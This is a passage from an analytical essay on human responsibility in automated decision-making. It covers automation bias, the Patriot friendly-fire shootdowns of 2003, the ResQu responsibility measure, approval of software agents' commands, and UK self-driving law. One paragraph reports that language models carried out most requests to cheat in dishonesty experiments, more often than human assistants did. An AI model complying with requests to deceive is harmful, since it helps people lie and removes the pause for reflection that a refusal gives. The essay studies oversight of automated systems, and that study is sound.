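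The results probably differ because a statement of responsibility only assigns a role, whereas the participants in the 2000 experiment expected to justify themselves. Even that expectation does not reliably help, because accountability can reduce bias, have no effect on it or make it worse (Lerner and Tetlock, 2003). Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reports that Lerner and Tetlock's earlier review found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know who the audience will be.

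Wilkins also ran an experiment in which 40 people played a simulation with an automated partner. Half of them expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. On a hospital ward, the effect would have to last for years, but most such experiments are short, and Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long it lasts.

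### Whether people really blame the computer

Cummings's claim that people shift responsibility to computers depends partly on a set of interviews. Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, asked 29 male computer science students about two imagined failures, in which one computer gives a cancer patient too much radiation and another rejects a qualified job applicant. Most of the students (83%) thought that computers could make decisions or have intentions, but only 21%, about six people, consistently blamed the computer. It made no significant difference whether a physician, a hospital orderly or nobody oversaw the radiation system.

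The students' reasons weaken the claim further. Of the justifications for blaming the computer, 96% referred to its part in the events that led to the harm, while 80% of the justifications for blaming people referred to negligence or some other failure to meet a reasonable standard. Most of the students who blamed the computer therefore seem to have meant that it was causally responsible, which was correct. The interviews were also about other people's accidents, so they don't show whether these students would have felt less responsible for their own.

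### Distance and the Milgram figures

On distance, Cummings turns to the obedience experiments of the early 1960s. The psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell participants to give another person, the "learner", what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Cummings reports that 70% refused when they could see the learner, against 35% when the learner was out of contact. The original results, which Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, list by condition, are different:

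| Position of the learner | Gave the maximum shock | Stopped earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Another room, no cries | 26 of 40 | 35% |
| Another room, crying out | 25 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Same room | 16 of 40 | 60% |
| Same room, participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 70% |

The 70% figure is for the condition with physical contact, and the figure for having the learner in the same room is 60%. Distance still made a considerable difference. But hearing the learner's cries from another room changed the total by only one person in 40, and adding a sound or a picture to an operator's screen may have an equally small effect.

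Two of Milgram's other conditions are closer to the position of someone who approves a machine's action. When participants only read out the questions and another person gave the shocks, 37 of 40 continued to the end. Only one of 40 went to the maximum when participants chose the shock level themselves, without orders. Dividing the work and giving orders seem to have mattered at least as much as distance. But none of these experiments involved a computer, and Haslam and colleagues mention troubling discrepancies between Milgram's published accounts and what happened in the laboratory.

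The experience of drone crews also suggests that working at a distance, through a screen, doesn't always numb the operator. Some crew members have described guilt and lasting distress after strikes they carried out from another continent. A drone's camera can show them the same person for days, and then the aftermath of the strike, which the crew of a passing bomber would never see. Their distress doesn't prove that they deliberated carefully before the strike.

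### The sense of control

Psychologists have measured the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) had 13 people supervise a simulated aircraft and steer it away from other traffic at four levels of automation. At the lowest level, the participant chose a new heading, set it and engaged it. At the second, the system chose the heading, and at the third, the system both chose and set it. At the highest, the participant only watched.

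Participants rated how strongly they felt they had caused each manoeuvre. They also estimated the delay between the command and its result, which tends to seem shorter to people who feel in control. The ratings fell with each increase in automation, and the estimated delays grew.

This supports the first step of Cummings's argument but also shows an ambiguity in it. The participants felt less in control because they had less control. In Douer and Meyer's model, an operator with the final say can still have little influence, and an operator who senses this is right. An interface that restored the feeling of control without the influence would mislead the operator, and perhaps later a court.

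Automation can also strengthen an operator's sense of agency. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) had people follow a moving target with a joystick while a program assisted them. Their sense of agency grew with the amount of assistance and began to decline only when automation exceeded 90%. These participants acted continuously, whereas Berberian's gave up whole stages of the decision, which may explain the different results.

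The number of options also matters. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on how people interact with automated agents, describes an experiment in which participants felt the most agency when they had the most alternatives and the least when they had only one. A screen with a single recommendation and a "confirm" button resembles the single-option case. The review also reports that people feel less agency when they order someone else to act than when they act themselves, so commanders as well as operators may feel less agency.

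### Delegation and cheating

A weaker sense of agency matters morally only if it changes what people do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an interface's design can make people behave worse. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a simple program do it.

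About 95% of participants who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who specified what the program should report for each number. The share fell to about 50% among those who chose a set of example reports to train the program, and to about 15% among those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The results were very similar in a second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate.

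The researchers suggest that a dial lets people benefit from a lie without having to spell it out. Their experiment is the nearest thing to a test of a moral buffer, because everyone faced the same temptation and only the interface differed. But Köbis and colleagues counted every setting short of full accuracy as cheating, even if it was only one notch away, though the main findings also held when they analysed the numbers reported. Participants could earn at most 60 cents, and nobody was hurt. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the interface changed behaviour, but not that it did so by creating the psychological distance Cummings describes.

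Participants in a later study gave their instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter asked for some cheating. They asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked human assistants. Across this task and another about declaring income for tax, human assistants carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, while four language models, including GPT-4, carried out roughly 60% to 95%. Newer models may behave differently. But when an assistant refuses, the person giving the order has to think about it again, and a program that always complies removes that opportunity.

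Delegating to a machine can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when artificial agents acted for people in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The effect of delegation probably depends on what people have to specify and what is at stake.

### Design choices and how they fail

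Operators need good design as well as good training. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It also finds that different design philosophies carry different risks and that none is necessarily perfect. Much the same is true of the individual features a designer might add to help operators answer for their decisions.

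One option is to show the evidence before the recommendation, so that operators can form their own view. In the dosing example, the nurse would see "154 kg" beside the patient's name before seeing any dose. The controllers on the Vincennes would have seen that the airliner was climbing. People tend to remember best what they see first, which is a reason not to start with the recommendation. Kupfer and colleagues give similar advice, which is to show decision-makers data that is less aggregated.

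The main objection to showing operators the evidence first is that it takes time to read. Patriot operators could not have read much in the ten seconds they had. Too much evidence is also dangerous. Cummings attributes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partly to instrument panels that overwhelmed the controllers. A designer should therefore show only the few facts that could overturn the recommendation. If operators click past these facts within a second, or accept wrong recommendations as often as before, showing the evidence first has made no difference.

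Asking operators for a reason makes them justify an approval before they give it. The accountability experiments support this, provided that someone reads the answers. A reminder to verify is not enough. In another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation did not reduce errors, and neither did telling students that they must verify. The question should also be specific. On the ward, "Why this dose and not half of it?" would be a better question than "Reason?" *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a chapter on decision support in the professions, argues that explaining why a model chose one result over another is more informative than explaining the result alone. It proposes more broadly that professionals should be able to challenge a system, not just receive its explanations.

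Writing reasons takes time, so a system that requires them only from operators who disagree makes agreement the easy choice. If giving reasons has become a formality, the records will contain the same sentence under hundreds of decisions, or reasons that merely restate what the program recommended.

A general warning that a program is fallible has a limited effect. The students in Skitka's 1999 experiment had received one and even underestimated the program, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, but they still followed most of its wrong recommendations. Training that described the typical errors worked better, reducing the number of wrong recommendations followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, though it had no effect on missed events. A designer can be even more specific by stating the uncertainty in each case, for example by flagging a weight that is implausible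 for the patient's height.

Operators can give a displayed percentage too much weight. A figure from APACHE describes a group of similar patients, but on a screen it looks like a fact about the person in the bed. Some familiarity with AI does not necessarily prevent over-reliance. RAND cites a study of clinical decision support in which people with moderate AI knowledge relied too heavily on the system, more than novices or experts did. The confidence display is not working if operators accept recommendations at 60% confidence as readily as at 95%, or if they reject everything below some round number without looking further.

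Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people tend to make less effort in groups and may treat the computer as another member of the group. Friedman and Millett similarly advise designers to make clear which human is responsible. Naming one decider takes almost no effort and gives an investigator a place to start, but the evidence that it improves decisions is weak. In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, crews of two made about as many errors as people working alone, though the co-pilots were also busy with multiplication problems. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, people who knew they were responsible didn't check more.

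If the person named as responsible has no real influence over the decisions, there are usually signs well before an accident. That person can't describe yesterday's cases, approves more cases in an hour than anyone could read, or is logged in while a colleague does the approving.

The most direct way to counter a moral buffer is to show operators the consequences of their decisions, but this is also the hardest to get right. Milgram's results suggest that a faint reminder of the victim has little effect, while drone crews' accounts suggest that a vivid one can do the operator lasting harm. A vivid reminder may also distort the decision. For example, a photograph of a patient's family could lead a doctor to reject a sound recommendation to end treatment.

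An interface can show operators what a setting will do before they confirm it. For example, a program that reports die rolls and has a profit dial could state that it will report a six when the die shows a one. Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that let people claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret their instructions. They also recommend always giving people the option of doing the task themselves, which 74% of participants in their later studies said they would prefer in future. Designers should check whether operators hide the display of consequences, and whether they begin to refuse right and wrong recommendations equally often. Equal refusal would mean that the display has made operators more reluctant to act but no better at judging when they should.

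## Testing whether the operator can change the outcome

An operator who sees the right evidence may still be unable to prevent a mistake, either because there is too little time to act or because the operator follows the machine so consistently that the machine in effect makes the final decision. Two tests can reveal this, ideally before anyone relies on the system. A practical test checks whether the operator has the time, information and authority to intervene. A statistical test measures how unpredictable the operator's decisions remain to someone who already knows the machine's output.

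### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its computers classify what the radar detects and, according to MIT Technology Review, show the crew the results as icons. An operator must authorise firing in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, reports that one of the manufacturer's engineers told him they had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard. The US built Safeguard to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more cluttered airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

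In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each step of an engagement. The Army left the war with great confidence in the system, but Hawley heard several accounts of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper on what was known about people supervising automated systems, and urged the Army to be cautious with the automatic mode. The Army instead shortened training and staffed its crews with less experienced people.

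The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the shooting down of a British Tornado early on 23 March 2003, as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The computer of a Patriot missile battery classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the battery crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. They sent a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did, killing both members of the Tornado's crew.

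Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it. Nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts that about a week after that, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

Patriot shot down the F/A-18 because a precaution failed. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's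 seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory says 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war were friendly fire, which matches Hawley's count of two out of 11. *Machine Failing* gives 25%, or three out of 12, but that count includes the F-16, which Patriot never fired at.

### Whether the crews could have intervened

Accounts differ on how much time the crews had. Cummings, who misdates the shootdowns to 2004, says they had ten seconds to veto, but the British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The two figures may describe different things, because that crew chose to launch, whereas a veto matters only when the system is about to fire by itself.

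The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. So a minute might have been enough to change the outcome if the crew had spent it waiting. But their training discouraged waiting. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which is sensible advice when a real missile is approaching.

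The battery's crew also had little information that didn't come from the computer. Their one independent check, the IFF signal, failed because of problems in both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, that its crew didn't know about. The battery was not set up to use a simpler, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft carried. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

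The Army already knew that a missing identification signal was weak evidence that an aircraft was an enemy. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as reporting that Patriot had positively identified too few aircraft in exercises in the region. The briefing recommended operating the system manually. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) had seen the same poor performance in many training exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

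The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad. Its programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide, not on those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The Defense Science Board calculated that the war involved nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to make a friendly aircraft a target eventually. An operator who knew those proportions would have had good reason to doubt an alarm, but the crews had practised on generic threats and not on recognising false alarms.

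The tactical director in the F/A-18 case had the authority to keep the launchers on standby, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries would fire as soon as the launchers were ready. Cummings adds that Patriot's displays were confusing and often incorrect, and that its operators lacked training in a highly complex system. An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch, while there was still time. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight, because he doubted that the launch crew knew they had fired at an F/A-18.

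Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Pentagon policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons, but he found that people treated this as little more than having "a warm body" at the controls. The general who asked for Hawley's review described the crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect anyone, however well trained, to supervise reliably under those conditions.

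*Machine Failing* traces the decisive errors back to how the Army bought the software. The manufacturer, Raytheon, moved in a fixed sequence from requirements to design to testing, and crews tried the system only near the end, when changing it was too expensive. Hawley recalls an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway. He also calls the shootdowns "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex systems make inevitable. *Machine Failing* accepts that label for the false track that led to the F/A-18 shootdown, because the track would have been hard to foresee, but not for the identification failures, which operators and pilots already knew about.

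The second view is more persuasive in the Tornado case. An exercise in which friendly aircraft approached with their IFF switched off would have tested what the crew later had to do. If experienced crews had shot down several, the Army would have known that its operators could not catch this error, and could have changed the classification criteria or the flight routes.

However, giving operators more control can weaken the defense. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and destroyed at least eight. Hawley acknowledges that if dozens of missiles attacked at once, a crew that insisted on approving each shot would probably let some through. The Defense Science Board nevertheless recommended more operator oversight, which would need new software, displays and training. By 2017, the Army was teaching crews to question the system's classifications,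 but Hawley reported that it had not made the training substantially longer. Crews in tests still made similar mistakes when something unexpected happened.

### Duty without authority

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled air defence in the war, barred Patriot crews from firing without specific authorisation for each shot, even in self-defence. This made another shootdown of a friendly aircraft less likely, but the ballistic missiles that the crews were there to stop often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask first. No more missiles came, but if one had hit before authorisation arrived, an inquiry would have found that a trained crew with a working launcher had not fired.

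Researchers call a duty without the power to fulfil it a responsibility–authority double bind. The solution is to grant the person that power or remove the duty. Better training or a clearer screen won't help, since the person may know what to do and still have to wait for somebody else. The tactical director could have stopped the missile but didn't realise that he needed to, so his case was not a double bind.

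A double bind is easy to overlook because it causes no trouble while the machine is right. One way to find it is to rehearse the worst case for each duty in the operator's job description. For a Patriot crew under the new rules, testers would measure the time from when a simulated missile appeared to when permission to fire arrived. If the missile landed before permission arrived, the crew could not meet the duty.

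*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes how people may react when they sense that they have little effect. Some stop making an effort, even when their intervention is needed, while others intervene more than they should to feel involved. Both reactions worsen the combined performance of person and machine, so giving a human a nominal role can be more harmful than giving them no role.

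### Taking over from a car

A driver usually has full authority to steer and brake, so when a car hands over control, the main question is whether the driver has enough time to act. Hawley expects hand-overs to be "problematic" when drivers are doing something else. Experience with older automated systems suggests that people who have not been actively controlling a system are slower to notice that something is wrong and then take longer to act. Simulator sessions can slow the loss of skill, but it is hard to train people for the rare, extreme situations in which they are most likely to have to take over.

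A driver can formally take over from an automated car too late to prevent a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h detects a blocked lane 200 metres ahead and alerts a driver who is reading. The car covers about 33 metres a second, so it will reach the obstacle in six seconds. The driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and start braking. The car's log then records the driver as in control, but only 33 metres remain and a hard stop from that speed takes about 80 metres. The car hits the obstacle at roughly 90 km/h.

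The driver could not have prevented the crash, whoever the law holds liable for those six seconds. A fair test of a hand-over therefore measures how long the driver takes to complete the right manoeuvre, rather than just to touch the wheel. It should also use the slower drivers in a trial as its standard, because the warning can come too late for them even when the average driver has enough time.

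Drivers may also lack independent information. Douer and Meyer point out that in fog, in a sandstorm or on a dark night, a driver may depend almost entirely on the car's sensors. The driver then has the duty and the authority to supervise the car but can hardly tell when it is wrong.

### Measuring the operator's share

An operator can have time, information and authority and still contribute nothing to the decision. Douer and Meyer repeat a thought experiment about a person who sits in a closed room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light comes on. A human approves every shot, but nobody would call this meaningful human control. With their Responsibility Quantification model (ResQu), they try to measure how closely an operator's position resembles that of the person in the room.

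The calculation uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain one is about something before finding it out. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time, one can almost always guess the result, and the entropy is only 0.08 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. Written out, with X for the operator's choice and p(x) for the probability of each option:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

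Now let Y be the output of a program that sorts cases into two groups, such as "target" and "not a target". Knowing Y usually makes it easier to guess X, because operators take some notice of the program. The uncertainty that remains, averaged over the program's outputs, is the conditional entropy, H(X|Y). The operator's share is the remaining uncertainty as a fraction of the original:

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

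If the operator ignores the program, knowing its output doesn't help predict what the operator will do, so the share is 1. If the operator always does what the program indicates, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0.

Suppose a bank's program flags half of all loan applications as risky, and a loan officer decides whether to reject each one. If the officer agrees with the program equally often on flagged and unflagged applications, the officer rejects half of all applications. H(X) is then 1 bit, so the share equals the remaining uncertainty and depends only on the rate of agreement. At 80% agreement, the share is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72. It falls to 0.29 at 95% agreement and 0.08 at 99%.

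The share measures how unsure someone who knows only the program's output would still be about the officer's decision, so it differs from the proportion of decisions the officer overturns. An officer who agrees with the program 80% of the time overturns one decision in five but has a share of 0.72. As agreement rises towards 100%, the share falls slowly at first and then steeply.

The equivalent formula in Douer and Meyer's 2018 paper is safer for repeating the calculation, because the 2019 paper has a misprint. The 2018 formula is [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X), where H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about X and Y together. The 2019 paper prints H(X) instead of H(Y) in the numerator. This makes no difference in the loan example, because both entropies are 1 bit. But if the officer rejected 20% of flagged applications and no others, the correct share would be 0.77, while the misprinted formula would give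 1.9, and a share can't exceed 1.

The result matters to banks because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to certain important decisions based solely on automated processing. Douer and Meyer expect institutions to comply by adding people who rely mostly on the program's output. These people would formally take part in the decision, but their contribution, as measured by ResQu, would be small.

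### The weapon example

Douer and Meyer first applied the measure to the simplified weapon described earlier. In their main calculation, 20% of objects are targets. They rate how well the program and the operator can each tell targets from other objects by detection sensitivity. This is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average target and the average non-target on whatever the program or operator measures. They tried values from 0.6 (poor) to 3 (very good).

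The operator's share depends most on the ratio between the two sensitivities. It is close to 0% when the program is more than three times as sensitive as the operator, and close to 100% when the operator is more than three times as sensitive as the program. If both are equally good, the share is between 40% and 60%. It rises to between 60% and 80% if both are equally poor, because a rational operator gains little from a poor program's advice.

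The operator's share also depends on whether the program's designers and the operator give the same weight to each kind of mistake. If the designers mostly want to avoid missing a target, while the operator mostly wants to avoid killing a civilian, a rational operator will rely less on the program, even a very good one. With a program three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share rises from less than 10% to between 40% and 50% when their thresholds for calling something a target differ by more than a factor of ten.

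Designers could therefore raise an operator's share of responsibility by giving the program priorities that the operator doesn't hold. This would improve the score but make the program less useful.

### Two laboratory experiments

To compare real people with the model's perfectly rational operator, Douer and Meyer asked 60 students at Tel Aviv University to play quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be taller, but the two groups overlapped, so the students couldn't reliably identify defects by height alone. A program also showed a red light for items it classified as defective and a green light for the rest.

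The researchers made the task harder for half of the students by increasing the overlap. Each student worked through 100 items with an accurate program, which caught 87% of defects and wrongly flagged 13% of sound items, and 100 with a less accurate one, which caught 69% of defects and wrongly flagged 31% of sound items. Students earned a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a sound item, and lost two for accepting a defective one. One student in each group won a cash prize in a draw weighted by score.

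In a second experiment, 30 other students all had the harder task and an accurate program. For half of the items, the program was set to be extremely cautious. At that setting, it caught 99.6% of defects but also flagged 65% of sound items, so a red light was right only about half the time.

| Students | Program | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
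| Harder task | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easier task | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easier task | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Harder task (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% |
| Harder task (second experiment) | Accurate but very cautious | 73% | 85% |

The model put the conditions in almost the right order, and the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98. But a correlation over six averages doesn't measure whether the levels are right. In two conditions where students who were bad at the task had the help of a good program, their share was more than three times the optimum.

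These students overestimated their own ability and overruled the program too often. In the first experiment, the students and the program together had a sensitivity of 2.0, while the program alone had 2.3, so the students would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the lights. A larger human share made the decisions worse. An organisation that set a minimum share for its operators could therefore be rewarding overconfidence.

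The students judged their own contributions fairly accurately, although their ratings depended more on how good they thought the program was than on what they had actually contributed. Douer and Meyer suggest giving operators continuous feedback on their own performance and the program's, which might have helped the students who overruled a better program. However, the participants were mostly engineering students doing a simple task with immediate feedback, whereas a nurse or an air-defence crew may not learn for days whether a decision was right.

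### Where the measure misleads

ResQu measures an operator's unpredictability, which is not the same as judgement. A loan officer who decides by tossing a coin has a share of 1. One who always does the opposite of what the program recommends has a share of 0, as does one who always follows the recommendation, because the program's output determines both officers' decisions.

Two sources can also agree because each is right independently. If a loan officer and a program each examine the same application thoroughly and almost never err, they will nearly always agree, and the officer's share will be small, even though the officer might have made the same decisions without the program. The measure captures only the human's unique contribution, not how much thought the person put in.

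It also ignores how much each decision matters. Suppose an operator agrees with a program 99.9% of the time, and the one disagreement in a thousand prevents a fatal overdose. If both outputs are equally common, as in the loan example, the operator's share is 0.01. A hospital that removed the operator because of that number would lose the decision that prevents the overdose.

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, unintentionally show another limit. They studied an Israeli dairy with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor reports that a tank is empty, an operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a full tank is empty, and pressing the button would ruin the milk. The operator can climb up and check the tank first, but this takes 15 minutes.

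The sensors' alerts are correct 99.975% of the time. Flushing a tank with milk in it costs an average of 5,040 shekels, and an unnecessary check costs 750. Even when an operator remembers filling the tank and suspects a false alert, the chance that the tank is empty is still about 99.8%. The expected cost is therefore 748 shekels for checking and about 11 for flushing. The best policy is to press the button every time, so an operator who follows it has a share of zero.

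The researchers then described a costly false alert to five people at the dairy. The control-room operator thought a colleague who had flushed the tank bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, chief financial officer, quality manager and production worker held the colleague highly responsible. In another version, the colleague checked the tank, found the alert was correct and delayed production by 15 minutes. The supervisor, financial officer and production worker still held the colleague responsible for the loss. An operator in that dairy could therefore be blamed either for trusting the machine or for checking it. The researchers acknowledge that five interviews are only anecdotal evidence.

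The managers' judgement was not necessarily a bias in the case described, though Douer and colleagues treat it as one because the operator's objective share was zero. A full tank lasts about four hours, and the shift supervisor had filled this one only half an hour earlier. Anyone who knew this would have had much stronger grounds for doubt than the average operator facing the average alert. The supervisor suggested that the operator could have called to ask, which would have taken far less effort than climbing the tank. The calculation doesn't include that option.

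The managers may still have been too harsh, since the operator was alone on a busy shift and had no particular reason to call. But an average over thousands of alerts cannot show whether one decision was reasonable. Douer and Meyer say their measure is meant to help design a system, not to find fault after a specific event.

The model also assumes that the operator, the machine and the conditions stay much the same. Fatigue, learning or a software update would change the score, so an organisation would need to measure it repeatedly. The practical test has to come first because the model leaves out time, and a high predicted share means little if the operator cannot act soon enough.

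### Responsibility for a single event

Another formula, the counterfactual pivotality model, starts from one known outcome. An action is pivotal if the outcome would have been different without it. Each person's causal responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that must change to make that person's action pivotal. If a committee of five approves a plan by three votes to two, each supporter's vote is pivotal, so N is 0 and each supporter's responsibility is 1. If the vote is unanimous, two other members would have to vote no to make any one member's vote pivotal, so N is 2 and each member's responsibility is 1/3.

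The dairy operator who flushed a full tank has a pivotality score of 1, because the milk would have survived if nobody had pressed the button. The same operator has a ResQu score of 0. The two scores are compatible because pivotality measures the effect of this press of the button, while ResQu measures how much the operator adds in the long run.

Douer and Meyer have good reasons for rejecting pivotality as a design tool. Pivotality requires a fixed set of actions and a known outcome, but a designer has to plan for many possible cases with uncertain results. People and machines also seldom act like committee members who vote separately. Their actions depend on each other, as when an operator becomes more willing to fire because a program has already labelled an object a target.

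Pivotality is closer to what someone investigating a single accident needs, but it assigns high scores too readily. Under any rule that requires human approval, the person who approved a harmful action was pivotal, whether that person was careless or had been shown false data. The tactical director whose order released the missile at the F/A-18 would score 1, and so would a perfectly informed officer who fired at the plane on purpose. To tell them apart, the investigator has to examine what each of them knew and had time to do.

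### Approving what a software agent does

Software agents are programs that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, such as editing files and running commands. Many ask the user for permission before some of these actions. An agent may ask hundreds of times in a working day, which makes it well suited to both tests, although ResQu must be applied carefully.

Suppose a coding agent asks a programmer to approve 1,000 commands in a month, and the programmer approves 990. The agent only ever proposes running a command, so its output never varies and doesn't help predict which ten the programmer will refuse. The formula therefore gives the programmer a share of 1. Yet each decision has only 0.08 bits of entropy, because approval is nearly automatic. If the programmer approves all 1,000, both entropies are zero and the share is undefined. The ratio alone is not enough for approval requests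 like these, and a team should at least report H(X) with it.

A programmer who approves 99% of an agent's commands may be inattentive, or may have a very good agent, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether the programmer is checking them. A better test is to plant some commands that are harmless but plainly wrong, such as one that would delete a disposable folder the task requires. If the programmer approves these as often as the others, the requests for permission give no protection. If the programmer catches most of them, a high approval rate is no cause for concern.

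Some users let an agent act without asking for approval. They are still on the loop, because they can watch the screen and interrupt, but a command may finish before they have read it. They therefore fail the practical test for any action that can't be undone. As with the drone that flies home after losing its link, the decisions to examine are the earlier ones, such as which folders the agent may change and whether to make a backup.

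## Assigning civil liability in advance by statute and contract

Legislators and companies can decide before any accident who will have to pay or face prosecution. A statute can make an insurer pay regardless of fault, excuse the operator for what the machine does, or require someone to supervise the machine. A contract can shift the cost between the parties who agree to it. Cars are the clearest example because control passes between the driver and the car, so legislators have to define when responsibility shifts.

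### The British user-in-charge

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the British government to authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally in specified places and conditions. The car must be able to do this without anyone controlling it, or monitoring it so they can step in immediately.

While an authorised feature is driving, the person sitting within reach of the controls is the "user-in-charge". Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives this person immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives. If the car speeds or fails to signal, the user commits no offence. The user can still be guilty of being drunk or unlicensed, of not paying a toll, or of walking away from a badly parked car. A user who tampers with the car so that the feature works where it is not authorised loses the immunity.

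When the car needs the user to take over, it issues a "transition demand", which gives the user a set time to do so. The government must set rules to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that users, including those with disabilities, can perceive the demand and have long enough to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely until the time runs out, and must handle the situation safely if the user does nothing.

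The immunity ends when that time runs out, unless the harm results from the car's failure to cope safely. For example, a user who sleeps through the demand could face prosecution if the car stops as designed but blocks a lane, though probably not if it veers into a barrier. Users who rely on the immunity must prove they were in charge and the time had not run out, so they will usually need the car's data.

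The Act also requires every authorised car to have a named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test. The company must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and a public register records its name. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the government can suspend the authorisation without the company's consent. For journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems.

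These duties are owed to a regulator and determine who must explain a failure. They do not provide compensation, which comes from an older law. The user's immunity covers only offences and penalty charges, not civil claims.

### The insurer pays first

Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated car causes or partly causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay for any death, injury or damage to property other than the car. The person behind the wheel can claim too. The insurer may then recover the money from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

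The insurer can reduce a payment if the victim's own carelessness contributed to the accident. It owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident was entirely due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when this was inappropriate. A policy may also exclude cover for an insured owner who failed to install an update they should have known was safety-critical. But if that owner's car hits a pedestrian, the insurer must still pay the pedestrian and can then seek the money from the owner.

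The main advantage of this rule is that an injured cyclist does not have to show whether the software or the user was at fault, or who was in control in the last second. Insurers are also better equipped than cyclists to sue carmakers. The disadvantage is that the carmaker pays only if the insurer recovers the cost from it. The insurer's claim is no stronger than the victim's would have been, so the insurer still has to prove that the software was defective.

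### The German driver and technical supervisor

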